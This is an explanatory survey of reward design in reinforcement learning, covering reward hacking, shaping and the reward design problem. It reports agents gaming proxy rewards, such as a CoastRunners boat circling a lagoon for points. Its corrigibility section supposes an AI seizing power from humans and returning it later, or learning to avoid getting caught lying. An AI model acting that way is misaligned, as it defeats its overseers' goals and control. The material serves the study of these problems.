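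1. Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: a preference for A over B survives if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

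Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose an owner likes fast deliveries but would not accept any chance of a broken vase to get one. Then no gamble between a fast delivery with the vase intact and a broken vase is exactly as good to the owner as a slow delivery with the vase intact, so no finite reward represents the owner's preferences over all gambles. A large finite penalty for breaking the vase may still make the right policy optimal in a particular room.

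The first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. Each history has a utility, and the reward for a step is the amount by which that step raises it. The fifth axiom removes the need to remember the past. With it, the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, so the theorem allows more than the single fixed γ of most reinforcement learning.

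A first step can therefore shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but can never reverse it. The grid task requires such a reversal, because going east is the better second step after east and the worse one after north. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of Abel's two-state example to this axiom.

They extend the theorem to a designer with a separate learning agent by using histories of what the designer observes, which can include more than the agent observes. The designer computes the reward and passes it to the agent. This lets a reward express more, so the owner can penalize the robot for a vase that broke out of its sight. But it doesn't make the reward easier to learn from, because a robot that can't see the vase can't easily tell what the penalty was for.

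Adding past results to the state also helps with attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose whichever number it did not get, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on the first result, but a designer who includes that result in the state can write an ordinary reward for the right choice.

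### Narrow tasks and broader values

Someone who rewards a robot for delivering parcels usually hopes that it will not violate their other values while earning the reward. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is guaranteed. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy reward and the true reward are not hackable, then switching to a policy that earns more proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

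In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

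The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose the set of policies under consideration contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and all those whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because returns are weighted sums of visit counts, with the weights set by the reward function. If neither condition holds, the weights differ enough that a small change in the action probabilities can raise one return while lowering the other.

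The condition is easy to meet. It holds for the set of all policies that can act at random, the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. If a finite set has at least two policies that behave differently, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, although it may be hard to find.

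A reward for a narrow task almost never ranks policies exactly as a person's broader values would, so the theorem rules out a guarantee that optimizing it is safe, but it doesn't show that harm will follow. The definition of hackability covers every disagreement, however small, and in either direction. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's reward would also count as hackable if the robot solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, which is no cause for concern. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do predict harm, but their theorems need stronger assumptions about scarce resources and diminishing returns.

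Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before deployment. Other options are to restrict which policies the agent can adopt or to limit how hard it optimizes.

### Means, ends and what counts as a state

To stop the robot from breaking the vase and gluing it back together, the designer can add a fact to the state, "the vase has never been broken", and require it to be true at the end. This turns a rule about how to make the delivery into a condition on the final state, which even a classical planner could handle as part of the goal.

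If the state contains the complete history, a designer can express any rule about means as a rule about which final states are acceptable. This includes "never run", "ask before opening a door" and "always go in the same direction". So whether a preference concerns means or ends depends partly on what the designer has put into the state.

Adding history to the state can greatly increase the number of states. One yes-or-no fact at most doubles it, and for the grid task the agent only needs to remember the last direction. But twenty steps with four possible actions already allow about a trillion action sequences. An agent whose state includes its whole history never returns to the same state during a run, which makes it hard to learn from experience. The agent must also be unable to alter the record. If the only evidence of a breakage is a heap of shards, the robot can satisfy the condition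 by getting rid of the shards.

A further problem is that preferences over whole histories can fit any behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah used this against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility will waste resources by its own standards, so a capable agent will act like a utility maximizer and therefore pursue goals. Shah replied that any policy maximizes some utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to each action the policy takes after a given history and 0 to every other action. This is the same as the reward that copies a policy, except that it also depends on the history.

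In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap it back. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they end up with, but getting cheap entertainment if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. The behaviour is the same either way, so it looks irrational only under an assumption about what the customer cares about.

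If a utility function can be found to fit any behavior, finding one that fits explains nothing. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but adds that a program which predicted the twitching from a utility function would be longer than one that just printed "it twitches again", and no more accurate. This suggests a rough test, which is that a description in terms of goals is useful when it is shorter than a description of the behavior. The goal "the parcel is at the door" is much shorter than a list of the right actions for every room, whereas a reward that copies a policy is as long as the policy.

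Byrnes is mainly interested in preferences that are not about the distant future. He calls preferences consequentialist if they concern only the state of the world after a course of action is over, and ideally long after. "There will be lots of paperclips" is a consequentialist preference. No ranking of final states can capture "the humans will remain in control", because it also concerns what happens along the way. The closest condition on final states is "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which an AI could satisfy by taking power from people now and giving it back much later.

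Here "state" means a snapshot of the world without a record of its past. Even without memory, a reward function can do more than rank snapshots, because it applies at every step. A penalty for each step on which humans are not in control would count against the AI that takes power temporarily. But a temporary takeover would still increase the AI's total reward if the gain exceeded the penalties, just as breaking the vase increases the robot's total reward when the penalty for breaking it is too small. The designer also has to define "in control" precisely enough to compute it.

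Byrnes proposes an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it leads to and how well it matches the idea of humans remaining in control, then combines the two scores. He concedes that how to apply this idea in unfamiliar situations is an open problem. One commenter objected that the proposal was too abstract to assess and asked to see "the humans remain in control" written as a mathematical function in a toy environment.

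A reward for respecting human control need not produce an agent that wants to respect it. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Reward Function Design* that if the reward depends only on visible behaviour, the learner cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. His argument concerns a hypothetical future kind of AI and is not based on experiments.

### Writing rules about means separately

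Instead of combining everything in one number, a designer can keep the reward for the task and add separate limits on how the agent achieves it. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent solves the problem

maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]
subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here E is the average over chance events, r is the task reward, each cᵢ is a cost for something the designer wants to limit, and dᵢ is the limit. Roy (2024) proposes this formulation in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a more direct way to specify behaviour, using costs that are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise.

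Suppose the parcel robot incurs a cost of 1 for breaking the vase. With a limit of 0, the robot must go around, and the designer doesn't have to work out that a penalty needs to exceed 0.154. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a discounted cost of 0.9, since the vase breaks on the second step. If the limit is 0.45, the best policy is to choose between the two routes by coin toss, for an average return of 0.66. This may surprise a designer who meant "be fairly careful", because the limit applies to the average over runs, not to each delivery.

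No single reward function would make the coin toss the only optimal policy. A penalty of exactly 0.154 makes the two routes tie, but then always breaking the vase is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate the independence axiom. Suppose the owner accepts at most a 10% chance of a broken vase. A fast route breaks it 15% of the time and a slow one never does, so the owner must prefer the slow route. Now suppose a coin decides whether the robot makes the delivery or stays at home. The fast route's risk falls to 7.5%, which is within the limit, so the owner must now prefer the fast route.

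Whether this counts against constraints or against the axiom depends on the case. A limit on the average emissions of a fleet of vehicles can sensibly work this way. It is odder for a single robot's choice of route to depend on whether a coin flip could have kept it at home.

Temporal logic lets the designer write the rule as a formula about the whole run, using ordinary logical connectives and operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "eventually the parcel is at the door, and always the vase is whole" excludes the robot with the glue. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) scores a policy by the probability that its run satisfies the formula. The score has no discount factor, so this formula gives the robot no reason to hurry.

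Since a formula is either true or false, it also can't express degrees. In a world without chance events, every deterministic policy scores either 1 or 0, so no formula can rank a quick delivery above a slow one and a slow one above none. "Always" is also very strict in a task that never ends. If the robot has a fixed chance of breaking the vase at each step, its score is 1 when that chance is zero, but 0 when it is even one in a billion, because the robot will then almost certainly break the vase eventually.

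A reward machine adds a small memory to numerical rewards, in the form of a finite set of internal states. It moves between these states according to what happens, and uses a different reward function for each transition. For the parcel robot, the machine could start in the state "unbroken", switch permanently to "broken" if the vase breaks, and reward deliveries only in the first state. For the grid task, its state could record the last direction so that it can penalize every turn. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, plus rules like these. However, they still use discounted returns, so a tiny change in a policy can only change its score slightly. They therefore can't reproduce the sudden drop from 1 to 0 that "always" can produce.

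Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and proved, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy orderings that the other can. Temporal logic and reward machines can each express orderings that the other can't. Both also can't express some simple requests. For example, if an owner wants a delivery to succeed at least half the time and doesn't care whether it succeeds more often than that, no score for individual runs can capture the request, because such a score would keep rewarding a higher success rate.

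A function of several expected returns can express this request, along with everything that Markov rewards, temporal logic and reward machines can. It can also express constrained problems, by ranking every policy that exceeds a limit below every policy that doesn't. But for this full expressive power, the designer may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 64 functions for the two-by-two grid and 40,000 for a room with 100 squares and four actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimize in general, and they leave open how best to balance expressive power against practicality. They also note that many methods for learning a reward from people rely on the assumption that a Markov reward can express what those people want.

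## How rewards for progress change what is optimal

A reward function can express a goal correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Until it first reaches the door, the rewards give it no basis for choosing one action over another. If every step offers two actions and the wrong one sends the robot back to the start, a robot choosing at random will get through 5 steps about once in 32 attempts, but through 30 steps only about once in a billion.

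A late reward also leaves it unclear which actions deserve the credit. Randløv's (1998) Danish article about teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and falls over. The penalty comes only after the fall, so it doesn't show which turn was the mistake.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise can be hard to learn from, so designers often replace it with one that gives feedback at many steps, as Booth, Knox and colleagues describe. A shaping reward does this by giving the agent credit for progress. But the agent then maximizes the total of all its rewards, and reaching the goal may no longer be the best way to do that.

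### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv's bicycle was a computer simulation. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. At first its only task was to stay upright, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Over 40 agents, learning to balance for 1,000 seconds took an average of about 500 falls. The agents could learn without rewards for progress because they fell often enough to get plenty of feedback.

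Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the agent the harder task of balancing while riding to a goal a kilometre away. A beginner who keeps falling off won't get there by chance, so they added a reward for riding toward the goal. When they did not also penalize riding away from it, the agent learned to ride in loops. It collected reward on the part of each loop that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

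The other well-known case is CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

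The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still about 20 percent higher than the human average, and higher than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

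*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This describes their effect reasonably well, although the reward for progress was already part of the game's score and OpenAI had not added it to help the agent learn. The paper also points out that a weaker learning algorithm may miss such a loophole and so behave more as the designer intended. A better algorithm can therefore make a faulty reward function more harmful.

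### A loop worked by hand

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, 5 steps from a door. It gets a reward of 1 for each step closer and 0 for each step away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it steps forward and back forever, its return is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, the same as that of the robot that paced instead of following its prescribed route.

If it walks straight to the door, where the task ends, its return is

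1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.10

so pacing earns more. A bonus for arriving comes on the fifth step and therefore adds 0.656 times its size. The bonus has to exceed about 1.78 for walking to the door to beat pacing from the start.

This is still not enough to make arrival optimal, because the robot has a better way to avoid the door. It can walk four steps, to just short of the door, and pace there for a return of about 6.55. For arrival to beat that, the bonus must exceed about 3.74. This threshold does not depend on the corridor's length, but it rises steeply with γ. At γ = 0.99 the bonus has to be about 49, because the robot discounts later rewards from pacing much less.

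In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses the same reward, 1 for a step toward the goal and 0 otherwise, as an example of a misaligned reward function. He also considers giving 0 for a step toward the goal and −1 for any other. The agent then gains nothing by looping, but it minimizes the number of steps the designer considers wrong. If somebody moves the goal, or the designer was mistaken about which steps lead to it, the reward function directs the agent to the wrong place. Giving −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal has neither problem, though it gives the agent no guidance about direction.

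Some designers try to block the loop with extra rules. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moves between street panoramas and succeeds when it comes within 100 metres of its destination. Within 200 metres it also gets early rewards, which grow as it approaches. A panorama 150 metres away gives half the reward of the destination. To stop the agent from circling the destination and collecting these rewards repeatedly, the designers gave them only once per panorama, and only when the agent was getting closer. An agent could still collect slightly more reward by taking a longer path. The reported results count only the rewards for reaching the destination, to make experiments with and without early rewards easier to compare.

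Even a small reward for progress can lead an agent to stop pursuing the goal. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that can repeatedly pass through a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. After each visit to the goal, the agent returns to a common state with a reward of 0, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, repeatedly going to the goal earns about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying there, but only about 0.21 by continuing to the goal. It therefore stays, which is the worst it can do under the true reward function.

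The loss is so severe because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Marklund and his co-authors add that reward functions learned from human choices can reward stepping stones in the same way.

### Payments that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of payment for progress that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how promising the state seems. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

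F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent receives it in addition to the ordinary reward. Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back to a less promising one costs something.

The proof that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives consists of adding up these payments along a path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted total is

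[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything between the two ends cancels, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change it because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start, which preserves the whole ranking of policies.

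In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the door, so Φ is −5 at the start and 0 at the door. The return from shaping should then be 5 whatever the robot does. Walking to the door earns 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on the five steps, which adds up to 5 after discounting. Pacing between the first two squares earns 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, −0.5 and so on, which also adds up to 5 after discounting. The table compares both kinds of reward, where B is the arrival bonus.

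| What the robot does | 1 for closer, 0 for away | Φ = minus the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the door | 4.10 + 0.656B | 5 + 0.656B |
| Paces from the start | 5.26 | 5 |
| Walks four steps, then paces | 6.55 | 5 |
| Stands still | 0 | 5 |

With the potential, any bonus above zero makes walking to the door optimal.

A lap of pacing, one step forward and one step back, earns 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the robot is then back where it began, two steps later, and the 5 it can still collect is worth only 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. The delay has reduced the value of that 5 by 0.95, exactly what the lap earned.

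### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that does not have this form, there is an environment where it changes the optimal policy. Such a reward can still be harmless in other environments. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for each step closer is harmless if the arrival bonus is 4 but harmful if it is 3. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use other shaping rewards, but a guarantee that holds in any environment requires a potential.

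Leaving out the factor γ can also change what is optimal. Suppose a designer sets the reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so that the robot gets 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step away. Pacing one step closer and one step back then yields 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted. If the robot ought to stand still to save its battery, and the penalty for each move is less than about 0.05, this reward would make pacing more rewarding than standing still.

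Grześ gives a more general explanation by writing the agent's problem in terms of how often it takes each action in each state. When the added rewards are potential-based, all their terms that depend on the agent's behaviour cancel, whatever the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The designer would have to fit any other form of added reward to those probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by identifying every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

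### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanishes only if the task goes on forever or the final state has a potential of zero. Grześ gives an example in which an agent starts from a state with potential 0 and can end its task in one of two states. The first brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the agent gets 100 + 9 = 109 for choosing the first and 900 for choosing the second, so the second becomes the optimal choice even though it brings no reward. The optimal policy changes in this way whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

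Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if the run ended only because time was up. The state can keep its usual potential when it comes up in the middle of another run. Withholding the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the two endings could have mismatched potentials too.

The correction can look like a penalty for finishing the task. If the corridor's designer uses 10 minus the distance to the door as the potential, the square in front of the door has a potential of 9. The door itself must have a potential of 0, so the robot gets −9 from shaping on the step that completes its task. Without this correction, the robot would keep the shaping rewards it collected along the way, and these could change which ending it chooses.

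The same correction would help with a problem Knox describes in self-driving cars. Suppose a car gets 1 for each of four stretches of road and then −1 for a crash. Its total is 3, while a car that stays parked gets 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher. If the potential were the number of stretches completed, with no discounting, it would drop to 0 when the crash ended the run. The car would lose the 4 it had gained for progress, finish on −1 and rank below the parked car. Knox and four co-authors made this comparison for nine published reward functions for driving, and seven ranked a crash halfway to the destination above staying parked. Rewards for progress may not be the cause in every case, since too small a crash penalty has the same effect.

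The guarantee also covers only which policies are optimal, not which policy a learner will find. If training stops early, or the learner can't represent the optimal policy, changing the potential may change the policy it ends up with. Knox remarks that people often overlook two assumptions behind potential-based shaping. The first is that the learner is tabular, meaning it stores a separate value for each state and action. Most current agents instead use neural networks that estimate the values of many states at once. The second is that the task is proper, which roughly means that if there is no discounting, every policy eventually finishes it. In the corridor with γ = 1, endless pacing would earn 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the total would never settle.

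### When shaping speeds up learning

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the payments do during learning. He considers Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate part of the way toward

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

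where r is the reward it has just received. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by exactly the same amount at every step. The extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that one learner gets as reward is already present, for the other, in the difference between the old estimate and the new target.

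The two learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, as most methods' choices do. Adding the same number to every action's estimate in a state doesn't change those differences. The safe way of rewarding progress thus amounts to a starting guess, which later experience can correct. Wiewiora therefore suggests that a designer whose task has a manageable list of states should set the starting estimates and leave the reward alone. Sutton and Barto advise the same for hints about good play in chess.

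Drawing on earlier work, Wiewiora notes that if an agent's starting estimates are below the true values, the time it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. When estimates are high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to another. When they are low, it may settle for the first action that turns out better than estimated.

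This can happen in the corridor even with a safe potential. If Φ is again minus the distance and the robot's first action is to bump into a side wall, which leaves it 5 steps from the door, shaping gives it −4.5 + 5 = 0.5. Its estimates for the untried actions are still 0, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate keeps bumping into the wall. Walking to the door is the optimal policy, but the robot never discovers this unless it sometimes acts at random.

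Adding 10 to the potential of every square except the door lowers every reward in the corridor before the last step by 1. Bumping into the wall now brings −0.5, while a step toward the door brings 0.4, so the robot soon moves forward. But it then receives −9 on the final step, and may need many attempts before its other estimates fall far enough that reaching the door looks best. The optimal policy is the same under both potentials, but the robot's learning is quite different.

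According to Grześ, the work on potential-based shaping identifies the optimal value function as the best potential. If the only reward in the corridor is 1 for arriving, the value of a square d steps from the door is 0.9ᵈ⁻¹. With this as the potential, every correct step brings a total reward of 0 and every other step a negative one, so the robot can recognize a mistake at once, before it finds out whether it reaches the door. But a designer who knew the optimal value function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an approximation, and it can mislead. For example, a potential based on the straight-line distance to a door behind a wall draws the robot to the point on the wall nearest the door, and the robot has to learn to move away first.

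For some learners, shaping may have no effect on exploration. R-max, a model-based method, plans as if any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to a state of the highest possible value. Grześ shows that the potentials of familiar states cancel out of these plans, but those of unfamiliar states remain because an R-max plan treats an unfamiliar state as the end of the path. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) causes errors when a real task ends, but here it steers the agent toward the more promising unexplored states. R-max keeps its theoretical guarantees as long as the potentials of those states are zero or higher.

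### Payments for progress in practice

Designers often reward progress without using the safe form. Knox and his co-authors reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They were confident that 13 used shaping and 4 did not, and considered the other 2 arguable. In four papers, the reward function penalized the car for leaving the centre of its lane, and in others it penalized changing lanes or overlapping the oncoming lane. A careful driver usually avoids these things as a means to a safe journey, but sometimes has to do them to get around an obstacle.

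One doubtful case was a program that received a command about which lane to be in, so staying in that lane could count as its whole task. The reviewers still leaned toward calling its penalty for being off-centre a shaping reward, because the command did not require perfect centring.

Knox reports that the team examined eight of the papers with shaping in full detail. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true one, used a recognized safe method, or discussed whether its shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one mentioned that it could do harm.

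*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) still uses rewards of this kind. It gives simulated cars 0.25 for each waypoint they reach, plus small rewards at every step for their position and direction on the road. The sizes of these smaller rewards vary randomly between cars to produce a diverse set of drivers. Even at the highest setting, a perfectly positioned car earns only about 0.0002 per step for its position, so it would need about 1,200 steps to match the reward for one waypoint. This limits how much the position reward can compete with driving, but its formula doesn't require the car to move.

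Knox recommends first writing a reward function that matches what people want, without any shaping, and adding a separate shaping reward only if learning needs it. The designer can reduce the shaping to zero during training, so that by the end the agent is learning from the true reward alone. Keeping the two rewards separate also lets the designer plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is collecting rewards for progress at the expense of the goal. In CoastRunners, tracking finished races alongside the score would have shown that the boat was staying in the lagoon instead of finishing the race.

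## Why the best reward depends on the learner

The same reward function can lead to different behaviour under different learning algorithms. Sutton and Barto show this with an agent that has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square. A cliff runs along the bottom edge between the two. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. There is no discounting, so the optimal route is the shortest one, right along the edge of the cliff.

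They compare two model-free algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which differ only in the target they move their estimates toward. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, while Sarsa's uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next.

Both agents take a random action 10% of the time, so that they keep exploring. With four possible directions, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square. Q-learning's target is computed as if the best action always comes next, so these slips don't lower the value of the squares beside the cliff. Q-learning therefore learns the shortest route and keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa's target includes the slips. Falls reduce its reward by about 2.5 on average for every edge square it crosses, while walking one row further from the cliff adds only two steps to the whole trip. Sarsa learns a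 longer, safer route and collects more reward during training than Q-learning does.

If the agents gradually stopped exploring, both would end up taking the route along the edge. Which route is better in practice depends on whether the agent will still slip after training.

Suppose the designer wants the Q-learning agent to stay away from the cliff. Raising the penalty for a fall from 100 to a million would not change the route it settles on, because an agent that follows that route without slipping never falls. A penalty for standing next to the cliff would work if the penalties along the whole edge added up to more than 2. The Sarsa agent needs no such penalty, so the designer has to write two different reward functions to get the same route from both learners.

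### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the learner part of the definition of a good reward. They distinguish the reward, which the agent learns from, from the fitness, which is a score for the agent's whole history. In animals, fitness would be reproductive success, and evolution would have shaped the rewards. For an artificial agent, fitness is whatever measure the designer cares about. Given a learning agent A, a range of environments and a fitness function F, the best reward function is

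R* = the R that maximizes E[F(the history of A learning from R)]

where E averages over the environments and over chance. Later work calls the search for R* the reward design problem. A reward function that makes the right policy optimal can be a poor solution to this problem if the agent never finds that policy. The definition also allows R* to look quite unlike F.

The main experiment takes place in a 6 × 6 grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. After eating, the agent isn't hungry for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly increase it.

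The agent used Q-learning. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 of them. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 when it was neither. It therefore favours drinking, which is only a means to eating. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only function also penalized thirst.

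Fitness peaked when this penalty made the reward for being both thirsty and hungry 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone, and it fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agent didn't eat enough. The best reward function avoids this problem because an agent that stayed at the water would still get −0.01 per step. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, that adds up to −1 over an endless stay, so two meals are enough to make up for it if they come soon.

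A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise matches fitness exactly, but the agent did very poorly with it. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward is never negative. With starting estimates close to zero, small negative rewards would push the agent to try other actions, as high starting estimates do.

The agent could learn the value of drinking from a reward for eating alone, given enough time and exploration, but rewarding drinking as well saves part of its limited lifetime. In every environment, the agent needs water in order to eat, so a reward for drinking helps wherever the water is. The water's location changes from one lifetime to the next, so the agent has to learn it, and this knowledge ends up in its value estimates.

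In a second experiment, food is inside two boxes, and the agent can eat it only in the step right after opening a closed box. In one version, there is no food during the first half of the agent's life, so it cannot gain any fitness then. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes during that time. When food appeared, the agent already knew how to get it and started eating at nearly its full rate.

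These were exhaustive searches over a few numbers in tiny worlds, with a fitness function the researchers could compute. They show that the best reward can specify a means as well as an end, but give no reason to think a designer could have guessed the penalty of 0.04.

### Rewards that make up for a limitation

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that when an agent is limited in some way, its designer benefits from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. In their first experiment, a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

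The bird learns a model of this world and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. Sorg and his co-authors added a second reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position. This reward makes the bird search the corridors systematically until a worm comes within range.

The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan 8 steps ahead, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere. The researchers conjecture that, in general, an agent without any limits would do best with the designer's own goal as its reward.

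Planning further ahead doesn't help if the agent lacks the information it needs. In the second experiment, the bird could plan without limit, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember which corridors it had just checked. With a reward for worms alone, it ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average, while a bird moving at random ate about 1,200. With the best reward that combined eating worms and trying neglected actions, it ate about 14,900. That reward gave almost seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating worms, although the designer cared only about worms. An agent that kept track of where the worm could be ate about 23,000, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.

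In another world, the bird's sensors could not tell apart the two squares inside a dark room, so its model of the room was always wrong. The best reward penalized places where the model made errors, and the bird learned to go around the room. Sorg and colleagues then used a world with a strong fan, which the bird's model also couldn't represent. The best reward for each world worked well in the other, and so did a version with rounded weights. A reward that compensates for a learner's limitation can thus be useful in other environments where the learner has the same limitation.

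The benefit extends beyond planners. A Q-learning agent that had to swing up a two-jointed pendulum learned faster with a reward for the height of the tip than with the usual penalty for each step. This was true at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest.

### What a learned reward can carry over

Exhaustive search works only for very small sets of reward functions, so Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed improving the reward during the agent's lifetime in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Zheng, Oh and colleagues later represented the reward function as a neural network that receives the agent's whole history in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019).

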